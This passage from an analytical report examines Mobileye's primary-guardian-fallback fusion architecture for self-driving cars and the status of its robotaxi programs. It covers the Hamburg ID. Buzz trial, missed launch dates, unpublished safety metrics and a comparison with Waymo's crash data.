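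Mobileye replaces the vote with three roles. The primary and the fallback are both complete self-driving systems, and each produces its own trajectory. The guardian only checks whether the primary's trajectory is valid. If it is, the car follows the primary, and otherwise it follows the fallback.

| Primary | Guardian | Fallback | Car follows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Right or wrong | Primary | Right |
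| Right | Rejects by mistake | Right | Fallback | Right |
| Right | Rejects by mistake | Wrong | Fallback | Wrong |
| Wrong | Rejects | Right | Fallback | Right |
| Wrong | Rejects | Wrong | Fallback | Wrong |
| Wrong | Accepts by mistake | Right or wrong | Primary | Wrong |

Every wrong result requires at least two failures. If each system fails with probability *ε*, and the failures are independent, the probabilities of the three wrong rows add up to *ε*² + 2*ε*²(1 − *ε*), or about 3*ε*², the same as for the 2017 majority vote. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz present this result as a theorem for PGF. It relies on the same doubtful assumption of independence that Mobileye makes when it multiplies failure rates.

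They also argue for training the systems separately, using a toy example with three inputs. Two are easy to learn and represent radar and lidar. The third, which represents the camera, is hidden in a combination of signals. Each input gives the wrong answer with probability *ε*. A single network trained on all three soon learns to rely on the easy inputs. It then makes few mistakes that could help it learn the hard one, so the network's error stays near *ε* for a long time. Separately trained systems combined by majority vote quickly reach an error of order *ε*².

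Engineers can avoid the problem in this example by training the camera part of a network first and fusing it with the rest later. The example is therefore a stronger argument against training everything at once than against fusion in general.

The layout of PGF, which Mobileye's *CES 2025* (2025) calls a novel fusion method, has a close precedent in a patent by Poledna (2021), *Fault-tolerant computer system for assisted and autonomous driving*. In Poledna's system, two parts produce trajectories and a third estimates the safe space around the car. A trajectory passes the check if it stays inside that space.

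### A stopped vehicle that the cameras miss

In Mobileye's example of a braking decision, the camera is the primary, radar is the guardian and lidar is the fallback. Suppose a car with this arrangement is travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary vehicle that its cameras fail to detect, and RSS has the same parameters as in the first example.

The primary plans to keep going. The radar has detected the vehicle, so the guardian rejects that plan as unsafe by the time the gap shrinks to 35 m. The car then switches to the fallback, which brakes because the lidar has also detected the vehicle. From 35 m away, the car holds its speed for half a second, brakes at 4 m/s², and stops after about 31 m, 4 m short of the vehicle.

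This works only if both radar and lidar detect the vehicle. If the radar misses it, the guardian accepts the camera's plan. If the lidar misses it, the guardian rejects the camera's plan, but the fallback also keeps going. In both cases, the car crashes even though one of its three sensors detected the vehicle.

Braking whenever any sensor calls for it would prevent those crashes, but it would triple the probability of unnecessary braking, according to Driving Vision News.

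The three roles don't correspond exactly to True Redundancy's two subsystems. Mobileye sets a reliability target for radar and lidar together, so meeting it would not show how often radar fails as a guardian or lidar fails as a fallback.

If the combined radar and lidar subsystem served as both guardian and fallback, it might handle the stopped vehicle better, because one sensor could make up for the other. But a single ghost detection could then make the guardian reject a good plan and the fallback brake unnecessarily. Mobileye uses the three-sensor arrangement to explain the principle, and Drive may assign the roles differently.

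### Failures that PGF does not catch

PGF can handle the failure of any one of its three systems, but it is much weaker when the primary and the guardian share a fault. Lanes are a worrying case, because Mobileye uses them to illustrate PGF and also takes lane geometry from its map. If roadworks have moved the lanes and both systems rely on the old map, the guardian may approve a trajectory into the wrong lane. A guardian that relied only on current sensor data would avoid this failure.

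A guardian is also difficult to test, because engineers need to know how often it accepts a wrong trajectory, and a good primary rarely produces one. They can insert artificial errors, but these have to resemble the real ones.

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a test that stages a hazard on the same road with different objects and layouts, to expose a driving policy that has only learned familiar scenes. The paper's guard intervenes more gently than PGF. It leaves safe commands alone and replaces others with the permitted command closest to the one the policy proposed. This avoids an abrupt change of plan, but the guard still needs correct information about the surroundings.

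A second fallback might make the system more reliable. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) compared several layouts using assumed failure rates. A two-out-of-three vote and a normal path with one safety path had similar reliability, because two failures were enough to disable either. A normal path with two safety paths was more reliable, because all three had to fail to disable it. For perception errors, though, the car would also have to recognise which path was wrong.

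### RSS and multi-channel designs

*The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) compares ways of handling functional insufficiencies, which are limitations in a system that is working as built. It cites an analysis of test drives in which these insufficiencies caused 69% of the disengagements studied and faults caused 14%.

RSS has been classified as a single-channel monitor. It checks a plan against the same world model that produced the plan, so it can detect a bad plan but not a missing object. A separate world model for safety checks can reveal the missing object, but if that model contains an object that isn't there, it can trigger a harsh and unnecessary manoeuvre. Comparing the two world models directly produces even more false alarms, because separately built systems constantly differ in ways that don't matter.

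The Safety Shell is an architecture with several driving channels and a method for choosing between them. In simulations, it was at least as safe as the alternatives, and the car could continue its journey under automation more often. This supports the case for multiple channels, though the results are only relative to the alternatives and come from the architecture's own designers.

Their criticism applies to RSS on its own. In Mobileye's 2020 description, RSS checks two world models separately, and PGF adds a fallback that can drive, so Drive is closer to the multi-channel designs in their survey than to a single-channel monitor. But Hanselaar and colleagues also note that when two channels disagree, neither has access to the truth. PGF handles disagreements by assigning fixed roles, which lets the car reach a decision without establishing which channel is right.

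*SafetyNet* (2021) gives some idea of what a checking layer can achieve. Its fallback layer replaces a machine-learned planner's trajectory when the trajectory fails a check, for example because it leaves the drivable surface. In simulation, the layer reduced collisions by 95% and close calls by 40%, but increased overly passive driving by 29.5%. A check of this kind helps when the plan is bad, but it cannot protect against an object missing from the world model it uses.

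## The robotaxi programs and their public safety record

Most of the public evidence about Mobileye Drive comes from one model, Volkswagen's electric ID. Buzz AD van. Since July 2026, a few of these vans have carried passengers in Hamburg, each with a safety driver aboard.

### The van and the companies behind it

MOIA, the Volkswagen subsidiary that runs the Hamburg service, presented the 27-sensor van in June 2025. By then it had been tested in Hamburg, Munich, Austin and Oslo, according to Auto Connected Car News' *MOIA Shows Volkswagen Autonomous L4 ID. Buzz with Sensors & Smartphone Access* (2025). Pre-series production, the trial run before regular manufacturing, began in Hanover in March 2026, with a plan to reach around 500 vans over the year, according to MOIA's *Europe’s first industrially produced roboshuttle with Mobileye technology enters pre-series production* (2026).

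Mobileye supplies the self-driving system and Volkswagen builds the van. MOIA adds the booking and fleet software and sells the package to cities, transit agencies and private operators. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the package also includes remote supervision, staff training and live monitoring of daily operations. The operator runs the service. In Hamburg the operator is MOIA itself, and in Orlando it would be Beep, an American shuttle company. Passengers in Los Angeles would book through Uber.

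After a crash, investigators might have to examine Mobileye's perception software, Volkswagen's brakes and the decisions of a remote supervisor who works for another company.

### What German law requires

Germany has allowed Level 4 vehicles on public roads since 2021, but a driverless service needs more than one approval. The federal motor transport authority (KBA) approves the vehicle. The federal states approve each operating area together with the municipalities, as Ortgiese (2025) of the German Aerospace Center sets out. The KBA can issue a separate permit for testing, according to a 2026 paper by the research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament.

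The Road Traffic Act requires the manufacturer to assess the risks and show that the vehicle meets the technical requirements. The vehicle's keeper must maintain it and provide "technical supervision", meaning a person who can approve a manoeuvre remotely or switch the system off, but who doesn't have to watch the road all the time.

Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 also provides a European route, under which the KBA can issue type approvals valid throughout the EU, so far only for small production series. Before applying, the manufacturer needs a certificate for its safety management system, according to KBA's *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*. TÜV SÜD's favourable audit of Mobileye's system should help, but if Volkswagen is the applicant, it needs its own certificate.

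The regulation's suggested limit is one death per ten million hours of operation, though manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. Testing the suggested limit directly would take about 30 million hours of operation without a death, so the KBA has to judge the manufacturer's argument instead. For Mobileye's system, that argument depends heavily on the two subsystems being independent.

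The Hamburg vans had not reached driver-out operation by late October 2026. Gasgoo's *Mobileye Q3 FY2026 Revenue Edges Down 2% YoY to $492 Million* (2026) mentions a recent approval in Norway but no driver-out approval in Germany.

### The Hamburg service

MOIA opened the service to preregistered residents in mid-July with up to five vans and planned to expand to ten. Rides are free. Passengers going the same way may share a van, and they get in and out at fixed virtual stops. The service area covered about four square miles at first and should grow to around 14, according to Popa (2026) in *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg*. Several thousand people had joined the waiting list.

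The trial is useful for learning whether people can find their stop, how long boarding takes and what happens when a van blocks a cycle lane, but it is much too small to measure the rate of rare perception failures.

It is also part of a wider public project. electrive's *Fully autonomous ID. Buzz AD from VW subsidiary Moia is now ready* (2025) reported that MOIA's booking system would combine several operators and vehicle types, including the Holon Urban, a shuttle that originated with the car-parts supplier Benteler. Shashua names Holon and Volkswagen as Mobileye's two major robotaxi customers. A photograph in Nahverkehr Hamburg's *Treffen mit Robotaxi-Anbietern* shows that Hamburg's transit operator Hochbahn had a self-driving Holon bus in the city in autumn 2026.

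MOIA may soon have competition in Hamburg. The city had relied mainly on its own shuttle projects for years, but its transport authority invited eight robotaxi providers to talks on 4 November about who may run driverless taxis there and on what conditions.

### Promises and outcomes

Mobileye has been announcing robotaxi services since 2018. Its current schedule comes from its third-quarter 2025 results (Mobileye, 2025) and the results it published in January 2026. Shashua added the Orlando date in Mobileye's *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026).

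| Announced | Promise | Position by early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Commercial robotaxis in Israel in 2022, with Volkswagen and the importer Champion Motors | No driverless service opened |
| September 2021 | Robotaxi rides in Munich in 2022, with the car-rental company Sixt | No driverless service opened |
| October 2025 | Driverless robotaxis in commercial use from 2026 | Public rides with safety drivers |
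| January 2026 | Volkswagen services in six cities by the end of 2027, and over 100,000 vehicles by the end of 2033 | Public rides in one city |
| July 2026 | Commercial deployment in Orlando by the end of the year | Tests on a closed track |

On 16 July, Popa reported that Volkswagen planned to launch in Los Angeles with Uber before the end of 2026. When an analyst asked on 23 July whether that was still on track, Shashua said Los Angeles was scheduled for 2027. Testing would start early that year, and he expected commercial driverless service towards the third quarter.

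Shashua told the same analysts that the launch in Orlando, the nearer target, was on track and that a demonstration the week before, which included remote operation and the customer app, had gone very well. Three months later, the Orlando tests were on a closed track. Moving from closed-track tests to commercial service by the end of December would be very fast.

In Globes' *Mobileye falls despite beating analysts on Q3* (29 October 2026), Shashua cites permits, public deployments and the choice of partner vehicles as signs of progress, "with driver-out performance remaining a critical milestone". The main promise for 2026 is therefore still unmet with two months left in the year. The Norwegian approval for public deployment doesn't change this, because such an approval need not include permission to remove the safety driver.

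The record of missed dates is a good reason to treat the next set with caution, but it is not evidence that the system is unsafe. If the vans haven't met their safety targets, keeping the drivers in them is the right decision.

Mario Herger, who writes a blog about driverless cars, called MOIA's schedule unrealistic in September 2025. In October 2026, Herger (2026) argued in *Wayve In, Mobileye Out?* that Mobileye was the wrong partner from the start, and that testing the vans and fitting them into public transport will take time. Most of his evidence is about the business: MOIA closed its ride service in Hanover, Volkswagen wanted to sell shares in MOIA, and neither Uber nor Lyft wanted to invest. So far he has been right about the schedule, but his verdict on Mobileye's technology is harder to assess because he gives no figures on how it performs.

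### Mobileye's own service

Mobileye plans to launch its own robotaxi service in at least one US city in 2027, using the same self-driving system. Moovit, its public transport app, would supply the customer app and the software that assigns vehicles to trips. Mobileye could also place its cars on other companies' ride-hailing networks or sell them to other operators.

This would change who is responsible for safety. Mobileye has so far supplied a system to companies that build and approve the vehicle, but Shashua said it would now take responsibility for "a fully validated driverless car". He also expects validation and software updates to be faster without a carmaker involved. He may well be right, but this would also remove one outside party with a reason to check Mobileye's work.

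Shashua estimated revenue of $125,000 per vehicle per year. A car with its sensors and computers would cost less than $100,000, and running it would cost a few tens of thousands of dollars a year. On these numbers, a car would pay for itself in little more than a year, but only without a safety driver, whose wages would use up much of the revenue. Mobileye would therefore have a strong financial interest in removing the driver while also making the safety case for doing so.

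As Popa pointed out, the plan also makes Mobileye a competitor of the carmakers that buy Drive. Shashua said customers had reacted positively overall because the plan means more investment in the shared system. In its July results, Mobileye (2026) warned investors that the launch, regulatory approval and public acceptance of the service may not go as expected.

### The Wayve reports

In early October 2026, German media reported that Volkswagen had chosen Wayve, a British startup that trains neural networks to drive. *Bericht* (2026), a FinanzNachrichten.de summary of a *Der Spiegel* article, cites three insiders and describes the deal as an attempt to catch up in autonomous driving. Herger took the *Spiegel* article to mean that Volkswagen would drop Mobileye.

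The headlines of the two German articles Herger links to don't support this. In their headlines, *Der Spiegel* reports that Volkswagen turned down Nvidia and chose Wayve, and the technology site heise reports that Volkswagen is working with Wayve instead of Nvidia. Neither headline mentions Mobileye. Herger himself writes that Wayve's approach is aimed more at private cars than at robotaxis.

The deal therefore probably concerns private cars. However, Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, lists Wayve next to Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles, the division that builds the ID. Buzz, among the companies in that month's news. The listing could refer to two separate stories or to a joint project, which could still be about driver assistance for human-driven vans.

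None of this establishes that MOIA is changing its supplier, and at the end of October Mobileye was still presenting Hamburg as its own deployment. In July, Shashua called the relationship with Volkswagen "very robust" and listed several joint programs, but he also said he didn't know how the carmaker's restructuring would affect its various activities.

### The red light in Jerusalem

The best-known public error by a Mobileye test car happened in 2018, when a camera-only car drove through a red light in Jerusalem while the company was demonstrating it to an Israeli television crew.

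Shashua said the camera had correctly recognised the red light, but the car ignored the camera and followed a signal from a transponder on the traffic light, which sent the light's state to the car by radio. He said the television crew's wireless equipment had interfered with that signal. Mobileye said it had never anticipated such a situation and that it shielded the electronics afterwards.

If this explanation is right, the camera correctly detected the red light, but the car didn't stop because the software relied on a conflicting radio message. Extra shielding addresses the interference, but it doesn't explain why the message could override the camera. A cautious rule would have stopped the car whenever either source indicated a red light, though it would also have caused some unnecessary stops.

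The incident involved an early prototype, and one error eight years ago is weak evidence about the current system. It is still relevant because it is an example of the failures in joining software that Abuelsamid warned about, and because a camera that reads traffic lights has few backups other than a radio link.

### What Mobileye and MOIA have published

Mobileye's July 2026 results and analyst call, and press accounts of its October results, describe the robotaxi program's progress by its launches and permits. They don't include the figures an outsider would need to judge the program's safety.

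| Measure | Public information | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Hours or miles driven autonomously | No total | How much evidence there is; needed to calculate any rate |
| Interventions by safety drivers | No figure | How often the system needed help, or seemed to |
| Crashes | No count or rate | Outcomes, including crashes that other drivers caused |
| MTBF of each subsystem | Targets, but no measured value | Whether each subsystem meets its own target |
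| Failures of both subsystems together | No figure | Whether multiplying the two failure rates is justified |

Shashua told the analysts that the robotaxi's key performance indicators looked very good and that Mobileye expected to reach its targets by the end of the year. He didn't say what the indicators were, what values they had reached or what values Mobileye would require before removing the driver. This is hard to reconcile with Mobileye's view that a developer should disclose which risks it considers reasonable.

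There are reasonable grounds for withholding intervention counts. Safety drivers often take over as a precaution, so a high count may reflect careful drivers, and companies count interventions differently. These reasons don't justify withholding total hours or crash counts.

Shashua said in July that a second generation of the software was replacing the first, and that a third would follow in about a month. A total of the hours driven so far would therefore mix several versions of the software.

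Audits supply only some of the missing evidence. In October 2026, TÜV SÜD confirmed that Mobileye's process for developing automatic emergency braking meets the ISO 21448 standard, according to PR Newswire's *Mobileye获得TÜV南德首张AEB检验证书* (2026). Emergency braking is a driver-assistance function, so the certificate gives no failure rate for the robotaxi.

More data may come from the United States. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving systems, with or without a safety driver, and publishes the reports. Once the vans drive on public roads in Orlando or Los Angeles, outsiders will be able to count their reported crashes. To calculate a crash rate, they would still need Mobileye or its partners to publish the mileage.

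### The comparison with Waymo

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has published far more safety data. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. But no safety driver was there to prevent crashes, so these miles are much more informative than the same number in Hamburg would be.

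Robotaxis with a good average safety record can still fail in strange ways. California barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November after several of its cars drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no crashes, so incidents like these don't appear in the injury statistics. Mobileye's second requirement, eliminating unreasonable risk, is meant to address this kind of behaviour.

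At an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, 270 million miles is about 13.5 million hours. That is a strong basis for comparing injury crashes, but it is less than half of the 30 million failure-free hours needed to test Mobileye's goal for perception failures directly. Waymo's cars combine data from cameras, radar and lidar, so the record also shows that a company can build good evidence for a fused system by starting with a small service and expanding it over several years.

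MOIA's vans have driven so little in Hamburg that even a perfect record would be almost no evidence that they are safer than human drivers. If all five vans had driven ten hours a day from mid-July to the end of October, they would have driven for roughly 5,000 hours, or 100,000 miles at 20 miles per hour. Human drivers would be expected to have 0.1 injury accidents in that time, based on Weast's figure of one in about 50,000 hours.

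MOIA would need about 150,000 hours without an injury accident to show with 95% confidence that the vans have fewer of them than that. Ten vans driving ten hours a day would take about four years to reach that total. The 500 vans planned for the first year of production in Hanover could reach it in a month. But as long as safety drivers are aboard, the count will leave out some of the crashes they prevent.
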